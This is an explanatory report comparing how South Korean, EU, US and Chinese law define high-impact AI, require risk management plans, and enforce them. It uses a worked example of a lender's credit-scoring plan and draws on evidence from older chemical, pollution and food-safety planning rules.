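# Risk management plans, social-impact monitoring and on-site inspections for high-impact AI

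## Which AI systems count as high-impact, and what can a regulator require of their operators?

Laws in several countries place special duties on organisations that build or use artificial intelligence (AI) where it can seriously affect people's lives, safety or basic rights, such as when a bank uses it to screen loan applications. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, lists loan assessment as a high-impact use, and the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, lists credit scoring as a high-risk one.

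Suppose the bank's system scores each applicant and turns some of them away. A regulator may then require four things of the bank. It must keep an up-to-date written risk management plan that sets out what could go wrong (the model might mark down everyone from one district, for example), what the bank does about it and who is responsible. It must monitor how the system affects people once it is running. It must give the regulator documents, data or access to the model on demand. And it must let inspectors enter its offices, examine records and question staff.

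Compulsory plans and monitoring are forms of management-based regulation, in which the state requires a firm to study and control its own risks but largely lets the firm choose how. The state could instead prescribe a technology, such as a particular test, or a result, such as a maximum error rate. The regulator can use information requests and inspections to check whether the firm follows its plan.

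### Selection by use

Legislators have mainly decided which AI systems carry these duties based on what people use them for or how much computation went into training them.

Article 2 of the Korean Act defines high-impact AI by its use. The English translation, CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), lists energy supply, drinking water, health care, medical devices, nuclear facilities, biometric analysis in criminal investigations, transport, school assessment and public-sector decisions such as who qualifies for a service. The bank falls under item (g), which covers judgments with a significant impact on an individual's rights and obligations, "such as employment and loan assessments". The government can add areas by presidential decree.

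Annex III of the EU Act is a similar list. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives exam scoring, CV-sorting software, credit scoring and remote biometric identification as examples. AI can also qualify as high-risk through Annex I if it is a safety component of a product, such as a lift or a toy, and the product's own safety law requires an outside check.

The two lists overlap a good deal, but the legal tests differ, so one law could cover a loan system that the other does not. Andrew Eichen's guide to the Korean law for the privacy association IAPP describes a two-step test in the guidelines of the Ministry of Science and ICT, which enforces the Act. The operator first asks whether the AI works in a listed area, and then whether it could significantly affect life, safety or basic rights. Human review matters a lot at the second step. A loan system is generally not high-impact if a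 loan officer with real authority examines the score and makes the decision, but it probably is if the officer merely approves the model's output. The operator must make and document this assessment before launch. It may ask the ministry for confirmation, though the ministry's answer does not bind a court.

EU law instead presumes that a system with an Annex III use is high-risk unless its provider concludes that it poses no significant risk of harm. The provider must document that conclusion and register the system. The exemption never covers systems that profile individuals, as credit scoring does. A conscientious loan officer's involvement can therefore take a bank's credit-scoring system out of the Korean category without changing its status in the EU.

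There are smaller differences too. The EU bans some uses of AI outright, while South Korea bans none, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act* notes. The edges of the Korean list are also blurrier. Kang Ji-won, a lawyer who spoke at a seminar in Seoul in November 2026, asked whether "loan assessment" stretches to insurance pricing or automated investing, and how to treat personnel decisions other than hiring. Annex III settles part of this by naming life and health insurance pricing, promotion and dismissal. With these differences in mind, "high-impact AI" can serve as a common name for both categories. (Confusingly, the EU Act has its own phrase "high-impact capabilities", which refers to the most powerful general-purpose models.)

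On the day the Act took effect, the Korean government said that only vehicles at Level 4 automation or above currently passed both steps, according to Kim in *South Korea enforces world's first comprehensive AI law*. A Level 4 car drives itself within set conditions, with no human on standby to take over. It seems odd that only vehicles passed, because the statute also names loans and hiring. The human-review test probably explains this, since a bank's system does not pass the second step if loan officers really do decide each loan.

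The January statement may no longer have held in December 2026. It described the systems in use at the time and set no legal limit, and industry observers already expected the category to grow. The ministry's guideline for operators contains a worked example for recruitment, and Kang treated loan screening as a high-impact use. Neither is a new official count, but a bank that relied on the January statement as an exemption would be taking a risk.

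### Selection by training compute

The other method classifies systems by training compute, regardless of their use. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and legislators treat it as a rough proxy for the model's capability. South Korea's threshold is 10^26 operations. Digital Today reports that a system qualifies only if it also applies state-of-the-art technology and risks affecting people's basic rights broadly and seriously.

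The number is a cumulative total of operations, not a speed. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would take about 3,200 years to reach 10^26. Ten thousand such chips running at full speed would take 116 days.

The EU's threshold is ten times lower, at 10^25 floating-point operations used in training. It applies to general-purpose AI models, such as large language models, which can do many kinds of task and be built into many systems. The AI Act presumes that a model above the threshold carries "systemic risk", but the model's provider may try to rebut the presumption.

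The Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* notes that Article 32 of the Korean Act covers systems above the compute threshold, that Articles 33 to 35 cover high-impact ones, and that both sets of duties may apply to a single system. Compute is easier to measure than harm, but a compute threshold would miss an ordinary credit-scoring model, which takes a tiny fraction of 10^25 operations to train even though a bank can use it to refuse thousands of people a loan.

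### Providers, deployers and operators

EU law divides the duties between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system or model, or has it developed, and offers it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system in its own work. If the bank buys its scoring tool from a software company, the software company is the provider and the bank is the deployer. "Operator" is a broader term for any organisation with legal duties for an AI system.

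The Korean Act divides operators into developers and AI-using operators. The Ministry of Science and ICT's guideline on operators' duties, *고영향 인공지능 사업자 책무 가이드라인*, defines a developer as one who develops and provides AI, and an AI-using operator as one who takes AI from a developer and uses it to provide an AI product or service. This differs from the EU's split between providers and deployers, because an EU deployer need only use a system, whereas a Korean AI-using operator must provide a product or service to others. The definitions therefore support Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), which rejects the Future of Privacy Forum's reading, written before the implementing decree, that the two splits are in effect the same. A firm that builds a customer-service product on another company's model and sells it under its own name is a provider in the EU but may be an AI-using operator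 in South Korea.

The EU Act puts most of the burden on the provider, while the Korean rules split it according to the stage of the system's life that each party controls, as Eichen explains. An AI-using operator that has not significantly changed a system can adopt the developer's measures for risk management, explanation and user protection, but it must handle human oversight and record-keeping itself.

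A company's legal role can also change. A Korean company that builds a general-purpose model into a high-impact system becomes a developer, with a developer's duties. In the EU, a company that turns someone else's system into a high-risk one becomes its provider. The new provider will need information that only the original maker has, and EU law is stricter than Korean law about sharing it. Under the amended Article 25, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the original provider must supply documentation, disclose known failure modes and give technical access for testing, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk use. A Korean developer asked for such material need only make an effort to cooperate.

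### The in-house gap

The Korean definitions depend on the word "provide", and at the Seoul seminar on 16 November 2026 Kang showed how a lender could argue that they do not cover it. *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선* (김, 2026) reports the reasoning. Under this argument, a bank that builds its own loan-screening AI and uses it only internally provides customers with loans, not AI, so it is neither a developer nor an AI-using operator. If so, it also has no duty to tell applicants about the AI, and people who do not know that a machine scored them are poorly placed to contest the result.

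Kang raised this reading so that the government would rule it out, not to claim that the law exempts such banks. There are already decent grounds for rejecting it, since it would leave the statute's reference to loan assessment with little effect. In Eichen's account, the ministry's guidelines exclude internal use for experimentation, testing or reference, which suggests that internal use for real decisions is covered. Eichen also reads the duty to notify as applying to operators that use a high-impact system to deliver another service. But the guidelines are not legally binding, and a bank could still try the argument in court.

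The EU Act leaves much less room for it. Under the Act, putting a system into service includes doing so for one's own use, so a bank that builds and uses its own scoring model is both provider and deployer.

### Where the duties apply, and from when

Outside South Korea and the EU, the rules cover different organisations. In the United States, the White House Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025, binds federal agencies. It treats AI as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, and it gave agencies a year to put safeguards in place. California's SB 53 covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but imposes its main duties only on those with annual revenue above $500 million. China's 2023 Interim Measures for generative AI apply to services offered to the public,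 with extra requirements for services that could sway public opinion.

| Regime | Who carries the duties | Plan | Monitoring | Information | Inspection | From |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Developers and AI-using operators of high-impact AI | Yes | Yes, as part of user protection; impact assessment only encouraged | Yes | Yes | 22 January 2026 |
| EU, AI Act (high-risk systems) | Mainly providers; some duties for deployers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 2 December 2027 (Annex III); 2 August 2028 (Annex I) |
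| US federal agencies, M-25-21 | Agencies that use high-impact AI | Testing and impact assessment | Yes | Reports to the budget office | No | April 2026 |
| US states: California, SB 53 | Large developers of frontier models | Published safety framework | Incident reports | Incident reports and risk summaries | No | 1 January 2026 |
| China, Interim Measures | Providers of public generative AI services | Security assessment for some services | Action on illegal content | Yes, including training data | Yes | 15 August 2023 |

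The EU's high-risk duties for Annex III uses were due to start on 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) entered into force a week before that date and delayed them by sixteen months, on the ground that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The delay also covers the rule that classifies systems as high-risk, so duties elsewhere in the Act that depend on that label, such as post-market monitoring (the collection and review of data on a system in use), in effect cannot apply until that rule does.

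For the bank, a transitional rule may matter more than the date. Systems already in service when the duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly. A lender that installs a scoring model in November 2027 and leaves the design alone could run it for years without the plan that a new model launched in January 2028 would need. The exemption depends on when the first unit of a given type and model lawfully went on the EU market or into service, so a competitor that installs the lender's model in 2028, with its design unchanged, is also exempt. Systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design has not changed.

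### The order of enforcement

A regulator that suspects a breach usually moves through five steps: a request for information, an investigation, a corrective order, a fine and finally withdrawal of the system from the market. The July 2026 regulation details these steps for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises certain AI systems. These are mainly systems whose provider also made the underlying general-purpose model and systems inside very large online platforms. National financial supervisors still oversee most of the AI systems banks use, but the sequence is much the same.

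The AI Office can send a company a simple request, which the company may decline to answer, or a binding decision, which it must answer. False or misleading answers to either can lead to a fine. The AI Office can open a formal investigation if it has reasonable grounds for suspicion, but it can use its powers, including inspection, before opening one. After opening an investigation, it must give the company its preliminary findings. The company can then offer commitments, and if the AI Office accepts them, they become binding and the case closes.

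Otherwise the AI Office issues a decision of non-compliance, ordering the company to correct the breach within a reasonable period. Fines for most breaches can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The company can then face periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover for each day it fails to comply. The AI Office must notify the national authority concerned before it orders a withdrawal or recall. These steps need not happen in sequence, and a system that presents a serious risk can reach the last step early.

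Korea's enforcement process is shorter. A suspected breach, a report or a complaint can trigger a fact-finding investigation, according to the law firm Shin & Kim, and the ministry may then order the operator to stop or correct the practice. The ministry is holding off on most of this enforcement for at least the Act's first year. Operators can be fined up to 30 million won, about $20,000, but only for defying an order, failing to tell users about the AI, or failing to appoint a domestic representative where a foreign company needs one. A bank with no risk management plan would therefore receive an order first, and would be fined only if it ignored that order. The fine would be trivial for a bank, and an order to stop using the system would cost it far more.

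## What must a risk management plan contain?

Requiring a firm to write a risk management plan achieves little unless someone can judge whether the plan is sound. South Korean and EU law set broadly similar requirements. A firm must identify the risks its AI system poses, estimate how likely and how serious they are, reduce them, decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and repeat the process as things change. Neither law specifies how much remaining risk is acceptable.

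### South Korea's Article 34

Article 34 of the AI Basic Act gives operators of high-impact AI five duties. They must carry out a risk management plan. They must also have a plan for explaining, as far as is technically feasible, the system's results, the main criteria behind them and the training data. They must protect users, have people supervise the system, and keep documents that show what they did.

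According to Shin & Kim (2026), a presidential decree also requires an operator to post the main points of its risk and explanation plans at its premises or on its website, along with its user protection measures and the name and contact details of whoever supervises the system. The operator may leave out trade secrets, and it must keep its records for five years.

The ministry's notice on operators' responsibilities goes further, but it was apparently still a draft in spring 2026. The ministry released it for comment in September 2025, according to Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*. *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*, by the law professor Park (2026), cites material from late March 2026 and still calls it a draft, although the ministry's own guideline already quotes Articles 4 to 8 of the notice. A companion notice for the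 largest models was also unfinished on 24 August 2026, when the software industry group BSA sent the ministry comments on it.

For high-impact AI, Article 34 only allows the minister to recommend that operators follow the notice, so even a final version would not bind them in the way the Act and the decree do.

The draft notice asks for a risk policy and for people to carry it out. In its guideline, the Ministry of Science and ICT breaks the policy into five steps:

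1. The operator plans how it will handle risk from design to retirement, and who is responsible.
2. It identifies what could harm life, physical safety or basic rights. A developer looks at design, data, training and testing. An AI-using operator draws on the developer's information and on experience in use, including accidents, complaints and repairs.
3. It rates each risk by severity and frequency, and checks whether some groups bear the risk while others get the benefit.
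4. It treats each risk by removing the source, reducing the risk, monitoring it (which can include insuring against it) or, if the risk is minor, accepting it.
5. It checks whether the treatment worked and revises the policy.

For the third step, the guideline includes a scoring tool that a Korean standards body published in 2024 for general-purpose AI. The assessor gives one to three points each for how well the system fits its goals and human values, when the harm would appear, and how widely it would spread, then multiplies the three scores to get a result between 1 and 27. An operator can use the results to rank risks, but can't determine from a score of 12, for example, whether to launch.

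The people who manage risk should be as separate as possible from those who plan and develop the system, and should cover technical, legal and ethical questions. A small firm can give the job to existing staff. If it builds on an open-source model, it often cannot fix the model's internals, so the guideline recommends testing inputs and outputs, tracking reported weaknesses, and preparing to switch quickly to another model.

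The other measures also give operators some discretion. An operator can explain consequential results in detail and minor ones in general terms. User protection covers lawful data collection, defences against attack and testing during development, and monitoring, feedback and compensation once the system is running. For human oversight, the operator decides when a person should step in, provides a way to stop the system, schedules checks and trains staff, but nobody has to watch the system at all times.

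Park thinks these duties apply the same requirements to systems that need different ones. Someone refused a loan needs to know the decision criteria, whereas test protocols and incident logs better explain the safety of a power plant's AI. He also thinks a firm that makes decisions about people's rights should have a human take part in each one, while the developer of a safety system should supervise it and intervene in emergencies.

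### Whom does the Korean plan protect?

Park's more serious objection is that the Act requires operators to protect "users", who may not be the people the AI is used to assess. Users are those who receive an AI product or service, and the ministry includes companies that deploy AI. In Park's example, one company develops hiring software, another resells it, and an employer uses it to screen applicants. The developer and the reseller have the duties, and the employer is the user they must protect. The applicant is merely an "affected person", whom only the optional impact assessment covers.

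In the same example with a bank instead of an employer and a borrower instead of an applicant, the bank's software supplier must write a plan to protect the bank, but the bank itself may not have to write one. Park reports that the ministry's guideline on identifying high-impact AI excludes firms that use AI internally to develop their own products or services, as well as those that offer the results of AI as a product or service. This gives a bank a stronger basis for the in-house argument that Kang described in Seoul.

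The point is not settled. Shin & Kim classes a company that develops generative AI and provides loan screening services, its example, as both a developer and an AI-using operator of high-impact AI. The example fits a firm that sells screening to lenders better than a bank that screens its own customers. The ministry's guideline on operators' duties recommends designing protection around affected people where they, rather than the users, would bear the harm, as in a nuclear plant. It also notes that Korea's credit information law provides for explanations of automated credit assessments and objections to them.

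Changes to the law may close the gap. Park notes that South Korea's presidential AI council has called for amendments to fix the Act's structure, and the ministry set up a study group in March 2026 to review the law.

### The EU's cycle

Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires the provider to have a "risk management system", a process that the provider must document and keep running throughout the AI system's life. The article protects anyone whose health, safety or fundamental rights the AI system could affect.

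The provider first identifies the known and reasonably foreseeable risks that arise when customers use the system as intended. It then estimates how serious those risks are, both in normal use and under foreseeable misuse. Misuse of a credit-scoring system might include loan officers accepting every score without looking at the file, or a bank applying a model built for car loans to mortgages. The provider must also consider whether the system could harm children or other vulnerable groups.

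The provider then chooses measures in a set order. It must first eliminate or reduce risks through design, as far as technically feasible. For risks it cannot eliminate, it adds controls such as human review. It also gives deployers information and, where appropriate, training. A provider that could remove a known bias by retraining its model therefore cannot just mention the bias in the manual.

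The system must be tested before it goes on the market, against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that the provider defined beforehand. The provider chooses the thresholds but cannot set them after seeing the results.

The provider next looks at the residual risk, meaning the risk left after these measures. Article 9 requires that the residual risk from each hazard, and from the system as a whole, "is judged to be acceptable". This wording comes almost unchanged from the EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices. It does not specify who makes the judgment, but in practice the provider makes it first.

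The provider must regularly review and update its risk management, since data from post-market monitoring may reveal risks that nobody foresaw. Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information, so it does not cover a bank's decision to lend less in a recession.

A bank that builds its own scoring model must do all this, though it can combine the work with risk procedures that other EU laws already require. A bank that buys the model mainly has to follow the supplier's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it and keep its logs.

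### Colorado's duties on deployers

Colorado's 2024 AI law made deployers responsible for risk management too. It covered lending decisions and required deployers to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination, run a risk management programme and carry out impact assessments. A bank that bought its model would have needed its own programme, whatever its supplier had done.

Park records that in August 2025 the legislature postponed these duties from 1 February to 30 June 2026. Legislators had failed to agree on amendments and planned to return to the law in their 2026 session, so a lender cannot assume from the June date that the original duties now bind it.

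### An invented lender's plan

The following example is invented. A lender uses AI to decide 20,000 loan applications a month. The model wrongly refuses 3% of them, or 600 people, where "wrongly" means that a full manual assessment under the lender's own criteria would have approved the loan. Loan officers review borderline cases and catch 40% of these errors, or 240. The remaining number is:

20,000 × 0.03 × (1 − 0.40) = 360 people a month

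The lender has set a tolerance of 400, so it judges the remaining risk acceptable.

The plan must contain enough information for others to check that judgement. Along with the final 360, it must record the definition of a wrongful refusal, the data and date behind the 3%, the test that produced the 40%, and the reasons for choosing 400. It should also name the person who accepted the remaining risk and the person responsible for the reviews, and list the alternatives the lender rejected, such as reviewing every refusal.

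The plan also needs conditions for reopening it. The lender has a margin of only 40 people, and fairly small changes would use it up:

| What changes, if the rest stays the same | Now | Remaining errors reach 400 at |
|---|---|---|
| Share of applications the model wrongly refuses | 3% | 3.33% |
| Share of those errors that reviewers catch | 40% | 33.3% |
| Applications per month | 20,000 | 22,222 |

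Two changes can also breach the limit together when neither would alone. If the model's error rate rises to 3.2% and the reviewers' catch rate falls to 36%, about 410 people are wrongly refused. A careful lender would reopen the plan before reaching the limit, perhaps at 380 wrongful refusals. It would also reopen the plan whenever it retrained the model, added a data source, entered a new market or saw a cluster of similar complaints.

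A model can get worse without exceeding a limit on the number of people wrongly refused. Suppose applications fall to 15,000 while the error rate rises to 4%. The model still makes 600 errors and the officers still catch 240, so the number of wrongful refusals stays at 360, but each applicant now faces a higher chance of one. The plan should therefore also limit the rate of wrongful refusals, in this case to 2% of applications after review.

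The average can hide a higher error rate in one group. Suppose 2,000 of the 20,000 applications come from one district, and 120 of the 360 uncorrected errors fall there. The district's rate is 6%, against 1.3% elsewhere. The lender's total is still below 400, but the Korean guideline's comparison between groups should reveal the problem, as should a proper Article 9 analysis of risks to fundamental rights.

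The lender also has to estimate the 3% error rate by reassessing a sample of refused applications, because it cannot observe whether refused applicants would have repaid. If its staff recheck 1,000 random applications and find 30 wrongful refusals, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.9% to 4.1%. Even if the 40% catch rate is exactly right, between about 230 and 490 errors could remain. The lender would need a sample of roughly 10,000 to be reasonably confident of staying below 400. Reporting "360, within tolerance" without the sample size therefore overstates the lender's certainty.

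Under EU law, the lender would have to do more than stay below its own limit of 400 wrongful refusals. If it could feasibly retrain the model and cut the error rate to 2%, the same reviews would leave 240 people wrongly refused instead of 360. Article 9 would require the lender to make that improvement, or at least show why it was not feasible.

### Plans for the largest models

California's SB 53 also requires developers of the largest models to write plans, but for catastrophic risks. The term covers incidents in which a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in certain ways, such as by helping with biological weapons or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. It would not cover a wrongly refused loan.

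| Rule | Main contents of the plan | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea, Article 32 | Identify, assess and reduce risks over the system's life; monitor and respond to safety incidents | The science minister receives the results |
| EU code of practice | Risk tiers, evaluations, safeguards, responsibilities and updates | The AI Office; the public may get a summary |
| California, SB 53 | Thresholds for dangerous capabilities, safeguards, outside assessment, security of model weights, internal use | The public, with some redactions |
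| New York, RAISE Act | A published safety framework, broadly similar to California's | The public, from January 2027 |

Article 32 currently affects few companies. According to Park, no Korean model had reached its compute threshold by spring 2026, and probably only a few American ones had. The main dispute is over companies that modify someone else's model. Under the August 2026 draft of the notice, a company whose substantial changes bring a system within Article 32 would take on all of the article's duties. BSA objects that such a company would have to assess risks from training it did not carry out, on data it has never seen, while the original developer might have no duty. BSA wants the company to be responsible only for risks that its own changes create. This seems fair, but nobody would be responsible for risks from the original training unless the developer also had some duty.

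The EU code is voluntary, but a provider that does not sign it must show another way that it meets the AI Act's duties for models with systemic risk. A signatory writes a Safety and Security Framework that defines tiers of risk, mainly by what a model can do, and explains which safeguards apply at each tier. The signatory must allow a safety margin and may go ahead with a model only if it finds the remaining risks acceptable.

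The code also covers who makes that decision. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four responsibilities that the framework must assign: risk oversight, risk ownership, risk support and monitoring, and risk assurance. Broadly, a board committee or independent body oversees the process, and the executives in charge of research and products own the risks. Another executive who doesn't run those products, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors their work. Internal auditors, with outside help where appropriate, check whether the whole arrangement works. The European Commission notes that providers must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. A chief risk officer may need computing power to test models, for example.

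SB 53 relies more on public disclosure. A large developer must publish its framework, follow it, review it at least once a year, and publish any material change, and the reasons for it, within 30 days. The developer decides which capabilities are dangerous enough to require action, but outsiders can compare its threshold with those of its rivals.

New York came closer to setting a legal limit. The RAISE bill its legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Before signing the bill, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that brought it close to California's approach instead.

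### Who decides which risk is acceptable?

The firm is usually the first to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and often the only one. The Korean guideline defines risk management as bringing risk to an acceptable level, and operators check for themselves whether they have done so, but it gives no figure for that level. Article 9 adds a test of technical feasibility but also gives no figure. Under the EU code, the provider sets its own risk tiers and must justify them.

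Some of this freedom is reasonable. Wrongful loan refusals, missed tumours and car crashes are too different for legislators to set one limit for all of them. Even within lending, a single figure could do harm. The lender could cut wrongful refusals by approving more people, some of whom would default on loans they could not afford. A legal maximum of 400 errors might also encourage a lender with 150 to put less effort into reducing them. And the firm usually knows its system, customers and data better than an official does, at least at the start.

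These arguments mostly support letting firms choose their methods. They give less support to letting the lender alone set the tolerance at 400. The lender pays for each extra review, but a wrongly refused applicant may lose a home or a business. At that tolerance, the lender could wrongly refuse 4,800 people a year, none of whom would have had a say in the figure, and still report that it had met its target.

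A firm can also keep its stated risk low by leaving risks off the list. BSA, which wants narrower reporting rules, warns that companies may assess fewer risks if they must report every one that materialises. It proposes limiting reports to serious harms. Whether or not that limit is a good idea, the warning is a reason for a regulator to check what a plan omits, as well as whether the firm followed it.

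Regulators can sometimes challenge a firm's judgement. Article 82 of the EU Act lets a national authority require action on a high-risk system that complies with the law but still presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. Technical standards could also limit the firm's discretion beforehand, and Park recommends that countries adopt international industry standards instead of leaving legal duties vague. Standards can specify how to measure wrongful refusals and how large a sample to take, but it is less clear that a committee of technical experts should decide how many wrongful refusals a society will tolerate.

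A more modest reform would require firms to publish the limit and the reasons for it, and to have someone outside the lending business approve it. If one lender tolerates 400 wrongful refusals a month and a competitor of the same size tolerates 150, the regulator could ask why the first lender's limit is so much higher. Current law does not ensure that anyone could make this comparison. South Korea's decree requires operators to post only the main points of a plan, and EU providers give their risk documentation to the authorities on request, not to the public.

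## Do compulsory risk management plans reduce harm?

Compulsory plans for AI are very new or not yet in force, so most of the evidence on whether they work comes from older rules for other industries. Since around 1990, US regulators have required similar plans from factories that use toxic chemicals, plants that could have a chemical disaster, and meat and poultry processors. Several measures of harm fell after these rules took effect, but it is much harder to establish how much of the fall the plans caused.

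### Why demand a plan instead of a fixed rule?

The main theory comes from *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer 2003). A regulator can prescribe a technology if firms are alike and their methods are stable. It can set a performance limit if it can measure results easily. If firms differ widely and results are hard to measure, neither approach works well. The regulator may then do better by requiring each firm to study its own risks, because the firm knows its operations better than an inspector.

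But a firm that knows its risks may still have no reason to act on them. Coglianese and Lazer therefore model two decisions: whether to plan, and whether to carry out the plan. Let C be the cost of planning, E(M) the net gain the firm expects from carrying out whatever it finds, and P the expected penalty for not planning. The firm will plan if:

E(M) − C > −P

In their example, planning has a 10% chance of uncovering a saving worth $1 million, so the firm's expected gain before planning costs, E(M), is $100,000. The firm will plan voluntarily if planning costs less than that. If there is also a 10% chance that planning uncovers a measure that helps only the public, and that the regulator forces the firm to spend $2 million on it, E(M) drops to −$100,000 and the firm would rather not plan.

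If planning costs $50,000, for example, the expected penalty must exceed $150,000 to persuade the firm to plan. South Korea's maximum fine is far below that, so on these figures only the threat of an order to stop using the system would persuade it.

Under the model, if carrying out the plan would pay for itself, the regulator only has to make the firm plan. If carrying it out would lose the firm money, which Coglianese and Lazer think is the most common case, the regulator must make the firm both plan and carry out the plan. A lender might gladly retrain an AI model that turns away good customers, but it has less reason to pay loan officers to recheck refusals, so a regulator would have to make sure the rechecks took place.

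Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, apply the theory to AI and argue that its systems, uses and harms vary too much and change too fast for one set of fixed rules. A ban on using race as an input, for example, would not stop a model from discriminating through postcodes. They also discuss a 2018 crash in Arizona, in which a self-driving test car killed a woman crossing a dark street. They suggest that an outside reviewer of the company's safety plan might have asked for more night-time testing, though nobody can know whether that would have saved her.

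They do think fixed rules are appropriate where the risk is specific. A law could require a chatbot to give details of a crisis hotline when someone asks how to harm themselves, and regulators could test an AI braking system the same way as any other brakes.

### Pollution-prevention plans

In 1989 Massachusetts passed one of the purest planning laws. Factories must study how they use toxic chemicals, write a plan to use less, and have a state-authorised planner certify it, but they do not have to follow the plan. Coglianese and Nash (2006), in *Management-Based Strategies*, trace the law to a cluster of childhood leukaemia cases in the town of Woburn, which many residents blamed on toxic waste. Campaigners seemed likely to win a ban or phase-out of many chemicals, and industry negotiated this law instead.

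The state credited the law with at least part of a 41% fall in toxic chemical use between 1990 and 1999 and an 87% fall in toxic emissions. But Coglianese and Lazer point out that many New England states without comparable laws also did better than the national average.

Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, carried out a stronger test. Fourteen states adopted planning laws in the 1990s, so Bennear could compare plants that had to plan with plants that did not over time, using data on just over 31,000 manufacturing plants. Plants under planning laws cut the total weight of their toxic releases by more than the others did, and were more likely to reduce pollution at its source.

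This design avoids a problem in studies of voluntary schemes, where the firms that join may already be cleaning up. Vidovic and Khanna (2011) examined one such scheme, EPA's 33/50 Program, and attributed the apparent reductions to other causes. Plants in Bennear's study could not opt in or out without moving or changing what they made. But states chose whether to pass a planning law, and a state where voters were angry enough to demand one might have put other pressure on polluters at the same time.

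There is also reason to expect the effect to fade. A factory will probably find its cheapest savings in its first plan or two, and a law that does not require it to carry out the plan does little to make it adopt the expensive measures that remain.

Reported declines may also overstate the real ones, because plants need not report a chemical if they use less than a threshold amount. If the threshold is 10,000 pounds, a plant that cuts its use from 10,100 pounds to 9,900 disappears from the figures while polluting almost as much as before. Bennear (2008), in *What do we really know?*, estimated that this could account for up to 40% of the observed decline in reported releases in Massachusetts. If the same share applied to the state's reported 87% fall, the real fall could be as low as 52%.

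Closer monitoring can also distort reported figures. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* notes that it may raise or lower reported pollution, depending on whether regulators can verify the reports. A fall in self-reported harm is therefore weak evidence that harm has fallen if nobody checks the reports.

### Chemical accident plans

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) runs a stricter programme for plants that hold dangerous chemicals. Congress ordered it in 1990, six years after a gas leak at a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. A plant must list its hazardous chemicals, work out how a catastrophic accident could happen, and write a prevention plan. Unlike a Massachusetts factory, it must also carry out the plan, and the EPA can inspect it without notice. The programme covers more than 15,000 plants, according to Coglianese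 and Lazer.

They cite a 40% fall in the chemical industry's damage claims between 1987 and 1997 as a sign that accident planning works. This is poor evidence for EPA's programme, because the agency only issued its rule in 1996. A similar 1992 rule from the workplace safety regulator could have contributed to the fall, as could Responsible Care, an accident-prevention scheme that the industry's trade association set up at about the time of the 1990 law.

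Even perfect records might not show whether the rule prevents the worst accidents, because they are so rare. If each of 15,000 plants has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a catastrophe each year, there will be an average of 15 catastrophes in a decade. A rule that prevents a third of them would reduce that to about 10. But even if the rule did nothing, a decade would have 10 or fewer about one time in eight. *Safety Regulations for High Hazard Industries* (Environmental Resource Center, 2017) makes the same general point in its summary of a National Academies report.

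The rule has also kept changing, according to the law firm Sidley's *Environmental, Health, and Safety Update* (2026). EPA issued an expanded version in 2017, but many of its provisions never took effect. The agency rescinded or modified many of them in 2019, then restored and expanded many in 2024.

In February 2026 EPA proposed to change the rule again. *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026) would revise provisions on outside audits, employee participation and the study of safer technologies, among others. According to AIHA's *EPA Proposes to Amend Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026), EPA wants to reduce costs and duplication, and argues that removing unnecessary burdens will improve safety. In August, Spencer Fane expected a final rule by the end of the year (*EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations*, 2026). EPA may therefore remove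 the 2024 additions before anyone can measure whether they prevented accidents.

### Food-safety plans

Meat inspectors used to check carcasses largely by sight and smell, which do not reveal bacteria. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) began to require HACCP ("hazard analysis and critical control points") plans. A processor must list what could contaminate the food at each stage, choose the points where it can control those hazards, and set a limit for each point. It must then check that the limits are met, keep records and correct any failures.

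Large plants started in January 1998 and very small ones in January 2000. Restaurant Business' *HACCP report reveals drop in Salmonella contamination* gives the share of samples that contained *Salmonella* before and after:

| Product | Before HACCP | 1998 to 2000 | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broiler chickens | 20% | 10.2% | 49% |
| Market hogs | 8.7% | 7.0% | 20% |
| Cows and bulls | 2.7% | 2.1% | 22% |
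| Steers and heifers | 1.0% | 0.3% | 70% |

The drop for chickens is large, but the plans were not the only change. The 1996 rule also set limits on *Salmonella* for each product, as Rose, Hill and colleagues (2002) explain, and all plants had to adopt written sanitation procedures by January 1997. A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effects of these three changes. USDA also warned that its first-year results, from 199 large plants, did not represent a random sample of production. WATTAgNet's *Will tougher Salmonella standards for poultry reduce human illness?* reports that changes to sampling in 2006 ruled out valid comparisons with earlier years, so later figures do not help much.

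Researchers at the USDA Economic Research Service tried to separate the effect of process rules, such as HACCP, from the effect of measures managers chose themselves. They attributed about a third of the reduction in positive samples to the rules and two-thirds to the managers' measures. The split varied a lot, and in about a quarter of plants the rules accounted for at least half of process control. If the one-third share applied to the chickens in the table, the rules would explain roughly 3 of the 10 percentage points.

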